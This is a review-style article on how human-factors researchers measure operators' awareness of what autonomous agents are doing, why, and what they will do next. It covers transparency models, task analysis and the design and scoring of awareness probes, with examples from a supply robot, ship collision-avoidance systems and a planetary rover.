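# Measuring how well operators understand what an autonomous agent is doing, why, and what it will do next

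## What it means to be aware of an agent, and how awareness is tested

An *agent* is a robot or program that selects and carries out actions towards a goal without step-by-step commands. Examples include robots that carry supplies, flight automation, planning software that directs several drones at once, and language-model programs that work through long office tasks. The *operator* is the person who supervises the agent and can intervene. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, have studied for decades how much operators know about the machines they supervise. They measure this mainly by asking operators questions with known answers during the task.

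The Autonomous Squad Member, one agent from this research, is a small ground robot in a simulated infantry patrol. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a robotic mule that carries supplies and drives itself towards a rally point. Its software takes in the surroundings, the remaining resources and the apparent state of the squad, then selects an action, such as moving forward, going round an obstacle or seeking cover.

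If the robot leaves its planned route, a soldier who is busy scanning for threats may miss the turn, or may think the robot is making for cover when it is still heading for the rally point. Another soldier may see the turn but not know the cause. The cause matters because a detour around a fallen tree needs no response, whereas the soldier might want to overrule a detour that saves battery but takes longer. A soldier who knows the cause may still not know how much charge the longer route will use or how late the supplies will be.

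### Awareness of a situation and awareness of an agent

The usual terms for these gaps come from Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher who defined *situation awareness* on three levels in 1988. At level 1, a person perceives what matters in their surroundings. At level 2, they understand what it means, and at level 3, they predict its state in the near future. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a research review with a military focus, still builds on that definition. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables* (Bhaskara, 2017) illustrates the levels with a military pilot who sees three enemy aircraft close together, infers their purpose from their position, and judges how likely they are to attack.

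Endsley (1995), in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, placed the levels within a theory of decision making and identified attention and working memory as critical limits on what an operator can take in. Because of these limits, an item can be on a screen for minutes without anyone becoming aware of it.

Some researchers don't accept that situation awareness is one thing. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who study cockpit automation, called it a label for a variety of cognitive activities. Other critics find the concept circular because an investigator can infer from a bad decision that the operator had lost awareness, then cite that loss to explain the decision. This is a strong objection to accident reports that reason this way, but a much weaker one to tests that score what operators know separately from what they do. This is a good part of the reason for testing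 awareness by asking operators questions.

*Agent awareness* is the part of situation awareness that concerns the agent's state, reasoning and projected actions. Endsley's *Supporting Human-AI Teaming* similarly separates awareness of the task, of the agent and of the teamwork between them. The distinction is easy to miss in practice. For example, a soldier can see a fallen tree but be wrong about whether the robot's sensors have registered it. The National Academies list other things an operator may need to know about the agent, including its current assignment, the validity of the data behind its output and its ability to do the current task.

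### What the agent's display should show

The most prominent scheme for deciding what to show operators is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) published it at the US Army Research Laboratory in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. They define *agent transparency* as how well an interface lets an operator comprehend an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning process. The model sorts the information that supports this comprehension into three levels.

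Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. For the supply robot, this includes its list of steps and its progress through them, so the soldier can check its actions against the orders. Interfaces most commonly show this information as a route on a map. One prototype interface for unmanned vehicles draws a possible path as a dashed line, which turns solid once the operator confirms the plan.

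Level 2 covers the agent's reasoning and the constraints and opportunities that affect its planning. The proposed design for the supply robot's interface lays icons over an aerial view of the possible routes. A hazard icon marks rough ground where the robot might overheat. A blue icon with a cell tower means the robot lacks information about signal strength, and a green eye means nothing blocks its line of sight.

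Level 3 covers projections: the predicted consequences of an action, its likelihood of success, and the uncertainty in both. At this level, the robot's display would show how fast it is using up resources and what that implies for the rest of the mission. *Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Chen, 2021) reduces the scheme to plain questions: What is going on, and what is the agent trying to achieve? Why is it doing that? What should the operator expect to happen?

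Two of the model's three main sources are Endsley's levels, which gave it its structure, and the belief-desire-intention framework, which Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff developed in computer science to describe rational agents. As Bhaskara explains, "beliefs" are the information an agent holds about the world, which it updates from its sensors, from messages and by inference. "Desires" are its goals, and "intentions" are the goals it has committed itself to achieving. These terms name parts of a program and don't imply that the agent has an inner life. For the supply robot, the blocked track would be a belief, reaching the rally point and saving battery would be desires, and whichever of these goals it is now acting on would be an intention. Designers can use the framework as a list of what an agent could show its operator.

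The remaining source is research on trust, in which John Lee and Katrina See argued in 2004 that people's trust in automation rests on its purpose, process and performance. Chen and colleagues explain these with the example of an unmanned vehicle. Its purpose might be to detect threats along a route. Its process determines whether it only monitors an area or identifies threats within a certain distance. Its performance is its record and capability, such as a tendency to be unreliable in one kind of terrain and an ability to mark threats accurately with a laser pointer. Lee later proposed that a display should show all of this, including the automation's history, in a form simple enough not to overwhelm the operator.

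The SAT levels overlap somewhat. The 2014 report lists an agent's past performance under both reasoning and projections, so a designer could justify putting a robot's record on rough ground at either level. Anyone who writes questions by SAT level has to settle such cases beforehand, or two studies will report "level 2" results that concern different things.

### Why a level on the screen is not a level of awareness

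Endsley's levels and the SAT levels are easy to confuse because their numbers match. Endsley's levels describe what a person knows. Understanding depends on perception, and projection depends on both. The SAT levels describe what an agent's display conveys, and a designer can supply one without the others. Chen and colleagues describe an operator under time pressure who may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome to decide well enough. A display for that operator could leave out the agent's reasoning.

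So a display can show level 3 information without the soldier having level 3 awareness. The soldier may be looking elsewhere, may misread the icon, or may have read it correctly and forgotten it. Conversely, a soldier who has worked with the robot for months might foresee a drained battery just from the route on the map, even if the display doesn't predict it. The table pairs some things the display could show with questions that would test whether the soldier knows them.

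| Level | On the robot's display | Question for the soldier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The new route and the current goal | Where is the robot heading now? |
| 2 | A hazard icon on the old route | Why did the robot leave its route? |
| 3 | Projected charge on arrival | How much charge will the robot have left at the rally point? |

A soldier can answer the question in the bottom row by reading the projected charge off the screen, without understanding why the figure is what it is, and will get the same mark as one who worked it out. A correct answer to a question about the future therefore shows only that the operator has the right expectation. To test whether the operator also understands the reasons for it, the researcher has to ask about them.

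Some authors use "transparency" for the operator's state of mind. Bhaskara defines it as the operator's awareness of an agent's behaviour, reliability and intention, which makes it circular to ask whether transparency improves awareness of the agent. Chen's definition only just avoids this circularity, since an interface that shows everything in an unreadable form hardly lets anyone comprehend the agent, and so hardly counts as transparent. Experimenters have mostly avoided the problem. In the five studies that Bhaskara reviews, the level of transparency rises with the amount of information on the display, so "high transparency" describes the display rather than the operator's awareness.

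The National Academies committee also distinguishes display transparency, which gives a real-time view of what a system is doing, from explainability, which gives the logic or factors behind an action or recommendation after the fact. In fast-moving work, the committee expects operators to depend on the display for decisions in the moment, and explanations to help mainly afterwards by improving operators' general understanding of how the system works.

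### Lyons's alternative

A year before the SAT report, Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research proposed a model that sorts information by subject. *Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013) first divides what a robot should convey to a person about itself and its world into four models. The intentional model covers why the robot exists and how it will broadly behave, including whether it may ever override a human order. The task model covers its current goal, progress, capabilities and errors. The analytical model covers how it reaches decisions, and the environment model covers the terrain, weather, hostility and time limits around it.

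His example is a search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. An operator who knows that it is checking a victim for signs of life will leave it alone, but one who believes it is returning to base will quickly suspect a fault. The analytical heading is useful in a similar way. Somebody who knows that the robot combines satellite images with ground sensors, and who learns that an enemy has compromised the sensors, has grounds for taking manual control.

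Lyons also describes what the robot should convey about the person. A teamwork model covers who is responsible for which tasks and how much autonomy the robot currently has. A human state model covers the operator's workload, emotion and fatigue, as far as the robot can detect them. The original SAT model has no equivalent to these two models, although its 2018 revision allows for information in both directions.

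Lyons's list is a fuller guide to what to display than the SAT model, but it is harder to turn into a test of awareness. It has no separate heading for projection, and some of its content, such as the robot's purpose, hardly changes during a mission; Lyons looks to training to convey it. The SAT levels correspond to Endsley's, so a researcher can show a class of information and then ask about the matching kind of knowledge. This is probably partly why the model is so widely used in experiments.

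### Reliance and workload

Awareness is worth measuring partly because it should lead to appropriate reliance. *Reliance* means acting on what an agent advises or does, and it is appropriate only when the agent is right. Chen and colleagues count accepting sound advice and overriding bad advice as proper. They call rejecting sound advice "disuse" and accepting bad advice "misuse". They also include the case where an operator rightly overrides the agent but makes a wrong correction, which a simple tally of accepting and overriding would hide. Their report uses "compliance" for following an agent's suggestions and "reliance" for how far an operator depends on the agent in place of other sources, such as intelligence reports, but usage varies between authors.

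Chen and colleagues say explicitly that a display should lower the operator's trust in an agent if it reveals that the agent is unreliable. A study therefore should not count rising trust as success without checking whether the agent was reliable enough to justify it.

*Workload* is the mental effort that a task demands. Researchers usually measure it with rating scales, performance on a second task or bodily signals. Chen and colleagues expected transparency to add to workload because it gives operators more to read, but also to relieve some of it when the agent does a calculation they would otherwise have to do. Workload and awareness affect each other but should be measured separately. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) had people operate unmanned vehicles on an inspection task, and found that awareness fell by about 20 per cent as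 workload rose.

### Ways of testing awareness

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier systematic reviews, identifies 38 tools. They fall into a handful of families.

A *probe* is a question about the situation or the agent that a researcher asks during or just after the task and scores against a known answer. With a *freeze probe*, the researcher pauses the task at an unpredictable moment and hides the displays, so the operator must answer from memory. The best-known version is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). With a *live probe*, the researcher asks one question at a time while the task runs and the displays stay visible, and records whether each answer is correct and how long it takes. The usual example is the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM).

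Operators may rate their own awareness after the task, most often with the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). A trained observer may also rate their awareness by watching them work, a method common in hospitals. Some researchers infer awareness from behaviour, such as errors or response speed. Others use eye tracking to record where operators look and for how long.

Behaviour is an imperfect measure of awareness, even though performance is what ultimately matters. A soldier may let the robot carry on out of ignorance and happen to be right, or may know exactly what is wrong and lack the time to act. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. Eye tracking does not interrupt the task, but it mainly measures perception. A soldier who glances at the hazard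 icon may not know what it means.

Self-ratings are easy to collect and work in the field, where researchers cannot freeze a patrol to ask questions. But people cannot report a gap they have not noticed, and the soldier who missed the robot's turn has no reason to feel uninformed. Endsley, who also devised SAGAT, compared self-ratings with scored probes in a 2020 meta-analysis. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that some of the underlying studies found moderate correlations between SART and probe scores, but most found no significant correlation. Endsley's explanation is that self-ratings reflect confidence and workload more than awareness. People who have just done well also tend to rate their awareness higher, even when they knew little.

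Probes take careful preparation and may disturb the task, and there is little evidence on how consistently they measure awareness. But they let researchers compare what operators know with how sure they are. The Quantitative Assessment of Situation Awareness, for example, collects a confidence rating with each answer. In one study that used it alongside SART, people who rated their own awareness higher were more confident in their answers but less often correct.

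## Choosing what the operator needs to know about the agent

Before writing probes, a researcher has to decide which facts about the agent to ask about. A ship's collision-avoidance system may hold the course and speed of every vessel in range, the state of its own sensors, the rules that apply and several possible manoeuvres. A supervisor needs only some of this information. If the probes also cover the rest, a low score may mean only that the supervisor sensibly ignored what they didn't need.

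The usual method for finding what the operator needs to know is *goal-directed task analysis*, which Endsley has described in detail. *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) summarises the steps. The analyst identifies the main goals of a person's job and the sub-goals under each, then lists the decisions each sub-goal requires. For every decision, the analyst works out what the person must perceive, understand and predict to make it. Each of these needs can then become a question.

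Haffaci, Massicotte and Doyon-Poulin (2021), in *Goal-Directed Task Analysis for Situation Awareness Requirements During Ship Docking*, give a worked example. They interviewed eight pilots who board incoming ships on the Saint Lawrence River and take charge of them. The task was docking at a wharf at right angles to the river, so the ship has to turn 90 degrees to enter. The pilots watched a video of the manoeuvre, described what they would attend to, and corrected a draft of the analysis.

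One of the eight main goals is to make the turn in the basin. To do this, the pilot must perceive the wind, the current, the engine power and the ship's position, understand how strongly the wind and current affect the ship's drift, and predict the ship's speed and position at the turn. The effect on drift is graded as low, neutral or high, so that item is already close to a multiple-choice question. The analysis produced 80 needs at the level of perception, 26 at comprehension and 10 at projection.

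Some entries cannot be turned directly into questions. For the decision about where to start the turn, the list gives "visual exploration", the electronic chart and reports from the officer at the bow. These are sources of information and have no right answer, so a researcher would have to ask for the fact the pilot gets from them, such as the distance to the corner of the wharf. Wang, Yu and colleagues, in *Mission-oriented situation awareness information requirements of submariners*, similarly criticize earlier studies for stressing the importance of information needs without defining the items precisely.

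### Supervising a ship that avoids collisions by itself

The docking pilots controlled the ship themselves, so their list contains nothing about what a machine has detected or plans to do. Once an agent takes over the manoeuvring, the analyst has to repeat the process for the supervisor's job.

For the thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, Koen van de Merwe and colleagues carried out a goal-directed task analysis of collision avoidance at sea with 11 navigators, using observation on the bridge, interviews and the international collision regulations. *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems* (van de Merwe, 2023) presents the analysis in two parts: a baseline for navigators who avoid collisions themselves, and a second part for supervisors who monitor a system and take control when necessary. The team concluded that supervisors need insight into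 how the system processes information to understand its decisions.

*Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, presents its display using a head-on encounter, which can illustrate how to get from a goal to a question. The ship is about to turn 12 degrees to starboard and give way, meaning it will keep clear of the other vessel. The display marks the vessel on a collision course in red. It marks another vessel in orange because the system classes it as important during the manoeuvre.

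The supervisor wants to get past both vessels safely and within the rules, and must decide whether to let the planned turn go ahead or take over. To decide, the supervisor needs to know which vessel the turn is meant to avoid, because the plan may no longer make sense if that vessel changes course. A suitable question would be "Which vessel is the system turning to avoid?", and the system's record supplies the answer. The supervisor should also be asked how much room the ship has to turn and what it will do afterwards.

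The task analysis identified what supervisors might need, but not how much to show them or when. To set priorities, van de Merwe and colleagues reasoned that supervisors would first want to know whether the system could avoid the collision. Their most basic display therefore shows only decisions and planned actions. A fuller version adds the system's risk analysis, and the fullest adds all detected vessels and the sensors' status.

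That order is plausible for a display but risky for a list of questions. A turn planned from faulty radar data can look sensible, which gives the supervisor no reason to look further. A test that covers only the planned action would not detect this problem.

The team also had two navigators talk through the display while looking at sample encounters. The navigators had to describe how the system would solve the conflict, rather than how they would solve it themselves. Questions for supervisors need to make the same distinction, since an experienced navigator may give their own plan and happen to match the system's.

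### A grid for sorting needs

A grid helps to find gaps in a list of what the operator needs to know. Its rows are the agent's state, reasoning and projected actions, and its columns separate facts about the agent from facts about its surroundings. The examples come from ships, a planetary rover and a robot that arranges blocks.

| | Facts about the agent | Facts about its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
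| State | Is the ship's radar working? How much charge does the rover have? | Which nearby vessels has the system detected? |
| Reasoning | Which of the robot's working assumptions has failed? | Which obstacle rules out a turn to port? |
| Projected actions | What will the ship do after this turn? How likely is the robot to finish its task? | How close will the other vessel pass? What change in traffic would alter the plan? |

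Questions in the right-hand column have to specify whether they are about what is actually there or what the agent has detected. For example, asking how many vessels are nearby would not show whether the operator knows that the agent has missed one.

The block-arranging robot comes from *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, by Cao, Crandall and Goodrich. Their software checks whether the assumptions behind the robot's decisions still hold, and uses the results to estimate its chance of success. At one point in a simulated trial, the estimate was about 5 per cent, and it would have been about 75 per cent if one failed assumption had held. Cao and colleagues count the estimate as information for both comprehension and projection. Its place in the grid depends on the question being asked. A question about why the chance is so low belongs with reasoning,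 and one about whether the robot will finish belongs with projected actions.

Researchers often give the top row little attention. Sanneman and Shah found that most research on explainable AI does not check whether people understood a system's outputs, and that users often receive no explicit information about its inputs. Researchers seem to assume that anyone can read an output off the screen, which may be true of a single label but is hardly true of a plan with dozens of steps.

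Facts about the agent's own faults are also easy to leave out. Van de Merwe and colleagues excluded bad weather and technical failures from their traffic situations to keep the variation manageable. Without such failures, "Is the radar working?" always has the same answer, so the question cannot be used to distinguish an alert supervisor from one who assumes all is well.

*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) reports a survey of 66 maritime professionals and students about an AI assistant for collision avoidance. Respondents worried about faulty sensors, jamming and false satellite positions. They also doubted that the assistant could handle a sequence of encounters rather than a single one. A list of what operators need to know would miss the questions these worries suggest if it were based on normal operation.

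Many studies don't list what the operator needs to know. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) reviewed 17 studies of transparency and found that only nine had measured situation awareness. Some of the instruments in those nine were self-ratings, which don't require the researcher to decide what the operator should know.

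### Sanneman and Shah's framework

Sanneman and Shah turn task analysis into a procedure for testing explanations. They sort what users need to know about an AI system into three levels. Perception covers what the system did or is doing. Comprehension covers why, and what this means for the system's goals. Projection covers what it will do next, what it would do in a similar case, and what would have to change for it to do something else.

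The researcher starts with a task analysis for each user, sorts the resulting needs by level, and writes specific questions for each need. The users then do a simulated task, which the researcher pauses to ask them some of these questions as freeze probes.

Their example is a rover that searches another planet for water. An engineer monitors its health and a scientist monitors its research. While the rover drives between two sites, the researcher might ask the engineer how much charge the battery has, how much power the rover needs to reach the next site, and whether the battery has enough charge for both the drive and the scientific work.

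The answers to these questions help the engineer decide whether to request a different action. But the engineer could answer all of them without knowing why the rover chose that site. The middle question is meant to test comprehension, and it does test whether the engineer knows what the battery reading implies. Under Sanneman and Shah's own definition of comprehension, though, the list should also include a question about why the rover chose the site.

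The AI researcher Tim Miller has pointed out that people who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. An engineer may want to know why a rover is heading for one rock and not a nearer one. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) applies the idea to ships, with a display that helps supervisors compare a collision-avoidance system's chosen manoeuvre with other possible ones. Test designers can interview operators to find out which alternatives they tend to consider, then name those alternatives in the test questions.

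The framework differs from the SAT model mainly in starting with the user's needs rather than with what the agent could disclose. It also covers machine-learning systems that make no plans. For example, the scientist may need to know about the inputs and outputs of an image classifier on the rover, or the features that strongly influence its decisions. The framework also allows for "what if" questions, which test more than whether someone has read the next step off a display. Sanneman and Shah regard the two schemes as complementary, and suggest that one could start with a display built on the SAT model and select from it what each user needs.

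The rover is hypothetical and the paper contains no experiment, so it is still unclear whether this procedure produces better questions than a careful researcher would write without it.

### How much to ask, and who decides

One choice is whether to ask operators only about facts that affect whether they should intervene. In *A situation awareness analysis scheme to identify deficiencies of complex man-machine interactions*, Van Doorn, Rusak and Horvath distinguish what an operator must be aware of from the larger set of information that a task requires. The smaller set depends on the system and the individual as well as on the goals and tasks. There is a strong case for asking only about this set, because every pause for questions takes time and each question should be able to reveal an important gap in the operator's understanding. But the questions should also cover what an operator needs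 to know to leave the agent alone, because an operator who cannot tell when a strange manoeuvre is harmless will interrupt good ones.

The argument against using a task analysis is that it covers only the decisions the analysts thought of. When something unforeseen happens, the supervisor has to rely on a general understanding of how the agent works. Van de Merwe's presentation, which draws on Endsley, separates this understanding of the agent's logic, reliability and limitations from awareness of how it is performing in its present context. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* includes both in one list of what a pilot must understand, from the system's capabilities and limitations to its mode, intended actions and confidence.

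It is better to measure operators' knowledge of an agent's general limitations separately from their knowledge of facts that change during a task. The limitations rarely change mid-task, so a researcher can ask about them before or afterwards and use pauses in the task to ask about changing facts that could alter a decision.

Another choice is who draws up the list. Experienced operators know which decisions are hard, but they may not be able to describe everything they use. Haffaci and colleagues acknowledge that their pilots relied on memory and on knowledge they could put into words, and that less experienced pilots might attend to different things. The researchers used the video and navigation maps to help the pilots remember, but could not observe the manoeuvre directly because of the pandemic. Operators of a new agent have a further problem, because they have only done the job without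 it.

Designers know what the agent computes, including assumptions that no operator would think to ask about. But they may overestimate how much of this other people will understand. Cao and colleagues judged their robot's explanations themselves, and admit they already knew what variables such as "hasPossession" meant. They expect that a study with users would require translating these names into ordinary sentences.

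Operators should identify the decisions they have to make, and designers should identify the facts about the agent that could affect those decisions. Observation can then catch what both groups overlook. Asking users which information they like is not a substitute for this process. *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2024) evaluated ship displays. Participants preferred the layers that supported projection, but adding layers did not improve awareness at every level.

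People in different roles need to know different things about the agent. The rover's engineer needs to know the battery level, while the scientist may need to know how the rover classified a rock. Both need to know which scientific activities it has planned. Giving both of them the full set of questions would penalise the scientist for not tracking the battery, which a good scientist may be right to ignore. Each should answer the shared questions and those for their own role, and the researcher should report the scores for each role separately.

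People in different roles also depend on one another. For *Situation awareness information requirements for maritime navigation*, Sharma, Nazir and Ernstsen (2019) interviewed seven experienced navigators. According to Haffaci and colleagues, the study found that navigators rely heavily on the pilot for certain information. A list of the navigator's information needs alone could miss this dependence. Sanneman and Shah recommend working out who depends on whom, then listing what each person must be able to observe, understand and predict about the others.

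### Signs of a poor list

If everyone answers a question correctly, the operators may be well informed or the question may be too easy. In the survey by Jirak and colleagues, respondents described traffic situations and said what they would do. Their answers mostly matched the expected ones, which the researchers had anticipated because the scenarios contained nothing unrealistic or deceptive. This did little harm in a survey of attitudes, but in a test of awareness it would leave almost no differences between operators to measure.

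A question can also be easy because general knowledge is enough to answer it. In a head-on encounter with a single motor vessel and no special circumstances, the collision rules require the ship to change course. A supervisor who knows the rules can say, without looking at the display, that the system will give way. Asking whether it will give way is more useful in crossing encounters, where either ship may have to keep clear. Van de Merwe and colleagues prepared 70 traffic situations that varied in encounter type and other respects, including 12 with no collision risk. A researcher can find questions that are too easy in advance by putting them to people who know the job but have not seen the agent's display. If these people answer as well as the supervisors, the question is not measuring awareness of the agent.

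Questions that concern no decision are harder to spot, since they may produce a good spread of scores. One way to find them is to ask what the operator would do if each possible answer were true. If the action is always the same, the question probably doesn't belong. Long lists of things to perceive are especially likely to include such questions. Haffaci and colleagues cite a simulator study of trainee officers by Christine Chauvin and colleagues, in which perceiving the elements of the scene was not a significant factor in decisions. Interpreting the rules and anticipating the other vessel's intentions seemed to matter more. More experienced officers may differ. A few questions about perception are still worth keeping because they help explain wrong answers about reasons and projections.

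A question that nearly everyone gets wrong may be badly worded, or may ask about something the display never showed. In the second case, if the task analysis shows that operators need the information for a real decision, removing the question would hide a fault in the display.

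## Writing, timing and scoring questions about an agent

To turn a list of what operators need to know into a test, a researcher has to word the questions, choose when to ask them and decide what counts as a right answer. Each choice can change what a study appears to find. An early experiment with the supply robot is a good example because its report gives the score for every question.

Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, had 45 students watch the robot cross a map in six simulated missions, with 15 students using each of three displays. The *status display* had coloured icons for the condition of four resources: perception, battery, mechanics and communication. The *zone display* added red and green areas where shelling, terrain or radio conditions might hinder or help the robot. The *projection display* also had icons for the resources'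 expected state at the end of the mission, and used opacity to mark uncertain zones.

Each student answered eight probes three times per mission, which meant answering each probe 18 times in all. These are the probes, slightly reworded, with their mean scores in per cent.

| Question | Status display | Zone display | Projection display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which resources are green now? | 92 | 86 | 87 |
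| Which resources fell most recently? | 79 | 87 | 76 |
| Which resource is of least concern? | 82 | 78 | 77 |
| How often have you stopped to answer questions? | 63 | 73 | 68 |
| When did a status icon last change? | 60 | 63 | 64 |
| How many hazard zones can you see? | 61 | 88 | 89 |
| What kind of hazard did the robot last cross? | 37 | 79 | 81 |
| Why did the resources fall? | 31 | 86 | 79 |

### Wording

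The question about the number of stops is about the experiment, so a student could answer it perfectly while ignoring the robot. The correct answer to the question about zones depends on the display. Taken literally, it is "none" for someone whose display has no zones. Using "How many hazards lie on the robot's route?" instead would give everyone the same correct answer.

The robot followed a fixed path and made no choices, so the "why" question didn't test whether students understood its reasoning. They could answer by naming the hazard the robot had just crossed. Among students who had the zones on screen, scores on the "why" question and the last-hazard question correlated at 0.82, so the two questions measured nearly the same thing.

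Vague words can also distort scores. Edgar, Catherwood and colleagues (2017), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness (QASA)*, tested 35 firefighters on a simulated factory fire with 42 true/false statements. Only about 10 per cent judged correctly whether there was "only a small amount of storage". If the statement had been clear but difficult, guessing would have given about 50 per cent, so a score this low suggests that the firefighters and the officer who wrote the statement had different ideas of "small".

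False statements take more work to write than true ones, because readers can often spot a true statement that has merely been negated. In *Quantitative Analysis of Situational Awareness (QUASA)*, McGuinness (2004) describes how his team tested statements for a multinational military exercise. People who knew nothing about the scenario judged from the wording alone whether each statement was likely to be true, and the team reworded any whose wording revealed the answer. Another reader checked that non-native speakers would understand the statements, and an intelligence specialist checked that the statements mattered to the operation.

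### Answer formats

McGuinness distinguishes *supply probes*, where people produce the answer themselves, from *selection probes*, where they choose among given answers. "How much charge will the robot have left?" is a supply probe. The correct answer is hard to guess, but the researcher must decide how close an answer has to be to count as correct. *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)*, a critical description of the best-known freeze-probe method, criticises the method because only a few of its questions allow a tolerance around the true value. The tolerance should depend on the task. If a soldier would make the same decision at 40 and 45 per cent charge, an answer that confuses the two shouldn't be marked wrong.

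True/false statements need a tolerance as well. Edgar and colleagues suggest that if a pilot should know the aircraft's height to within 50 metres, a false statement could be wrong by 51 metres. This seems too strict, because a pilot at 1,000 metres who believes the height is 1,040 meets the requirement but would probably accept the false statement that it is 1,051. To be fair to every pilot who meets the requirement, the false height should differ from the true one by more than 100 metres.

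Questions with several right answers need a penalty for wrong choices. Boyce and colleagues divided the number of correct choices a student picked by the number of correct choices available, and deducted nothing for wrong ones. If two of the four resources are green, a student who picks all four scores 100 per cent, the same as one who picks only the two green ones, unless the software limits the number of choices. Scoring each resource as a separate yes-or-no answer would fix this.

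"Don't know" is a useful answer in real work, but cautious people choose it more readily than bold people with the same knowledge. McGuinness's team told people who didn't know an answer to guess and mark their confidence as very low. This still records their uncertainty and gives everyone the same number of scored answers.

### When and how often to stop

*Measuring Situation Awareness*, a 2026 meta-review in *Human Factors*, collects the published advice for SAGAT. Researchers should wait at least three minutes before the first freeze, space freezes three to six minutes apart at unpredictable times, and use at least two or three in each scenario. Each freeze should last no more than two minutes and contain about 10 to 15 questions. That leaves 8 to 12 seconds per question, which favours short multiple-choice questions. Participants should have three to five practice trials.

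Researchers still dispute whether freezes disturb the task or mainly test memory, but repeated questions are a problem in any format. By the second mission, Boyce's students could have learned from the questions to note which hazard the robot had just crossed, a cue that a soldier on patrol would not have. Drawing different questions from a larger pool at each stop makes them harder to anticipate. Edgar and colleagues also suggest adding questions about irrelevant matters and leaving those out of the analysis.

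Random stops may miss the moments that matter most. If the robot changes its route twice in half an hour, few random stops will fall just after a change. A researcher can plan some stops for the minute after a change and others for quiet periods, so that operators can't infer from a stop that something has happened.

More stops give a more precise score for each participant, but they are not a substitute for more participants. Boyce and colleagues rightly averaged each student's 18 answers to a question into one score before comparing displays, because those answers all reflect the same habits and the same understanding of the display.

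### The answer key

The researcher scores the answers against an *answer key*, a record of the agent and its surroundings. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, point out that testers need either to pause the operation or to get accurate data soon afterwards on what was true. A simulator can save its full state at each stop. In a field trial, the researcher may need recordings from the agent, position data and an independent observer.

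The answer key for questions about an agent should record what was true, what the agent had registered, and what the display showed. Otherwise, when a soldier wrongly says that the track ahead is clear, the researcher cannot tell whether the soldier misread the display or the robot never detected the obstacle.

Each entry also needs a time, because an agent may change its plan after the task stops and before the operator answers. The researcher should normally pause the agent's planning along with the task, and score the answer against the plan that was current when the task stopped.

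It is best to settle the answer key before anyone looks at the results. Boyce and colleagues first counted "I don't know" as the right answer to questions about zones for students whose display showed none. After an initial analysis, they decided this was unfair and left those questions out of the comparison of all three displays. The decision is defensible, but a reader can't tell whether they would have made it if the scores had come out differently. Edgar and colleagues also removed questions afterwards: one for its wording, four because two firefighters disagreed about their importance, and six because the firefighters' combined rating was too low. That left 31 of the 42. Making such changes in a pilot study, with people who take no part in the main experiment, avoids the suspicion that someone chose the questions to suit the result.

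### Two keys for questions about the future

None of Boyce's eight questions is about the future, although projections were the main thing the projection display added, so the experiment could not show whether students absorbed them. The students also had little reason to look at the projections. When asked which parts of the display had been useful, 12 of the 15 students with the projection display named the current status icons and none named the predicted ones.

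Scoring a question about the future requires choosing between an answer key based on what the agent plans or projects when the question is asked and one based on what later happens. Suppose the supply robot projects that its battery icon will be yellow at the rally point. It then runs into deep mud missing from its map and arrives with the icon red. Three soldiers might answer as follows.

| Soldier | "What does the robot project?" | "What do you expect?" | Result |
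|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the icon and accepts it | Yellow | Yellow | Right about the projection, wrong about the outcome |
| Misreads the icon but has seen the mud | Green | Red | Wrong about the projection, right about the outcome |
| Reads the icon and has seen the mud | Yellow | Red | Right about both |

A single question such as "What colour will the battery icon be on arrival?" doesn't show which key applies. The soldier in the bottom row would probably say "red", and a researcher who scored that answer against the robot's projection would mark the best-informed of the three wrong. The same problem arises with actions, since an operator may know that the robot plans to pass a building on the left but expect a roadblock to force it to the right.

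Scoring an operator's answers against the agent's projection measures whether the operator knows what the agent intends or expects, while scoring them against the outcome measures whether the operator can foresee events, including the agent's mistakes. If the agent is nearly always right, the two scores will be almost the same. To separate them, the researcher has to include cases where the agent's projection fails for a reason the operator could have noticed.

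The outcome key has two problems of its own. A soldier who expects the battery to run out may redirect the robot and so prevent what they predicted. Luck also affects the outcome, so a sensible prediction can be scored wrong and a careless one right. In a simulation, the researcher can address both problems by running the mission many times from the saved stop without any intervention. If the battery ends up red in 80 of 100 runs, "probably red" is a good answer even if the battery ended up yellow in the original run.

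### Questions that one group could not answer

Boyce's students averaged about 63 per cent over all eight questions with the status display, 80 per cent with the zone display and 78 per cent with the projection display. Nearly all of the apparent gain from showing more comes from the three questions about hazards, which the status display never showed. On the other five questions, which every group could answer from its display, the averages were about 75, 77 and 74 per cent.

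Someone might reply that the display's whole purpose is to convey such facts. A soldier who doesn't know that the robot has just crossed rough ground is less aware of the robot's situation, whatever the cause. Green and colleagues recommend comparing operators' awareness with the new system to their awareness with the old one. That comparison should include facts that only the new system provides, because otherwise it couldn't measure the benefit of the new information.

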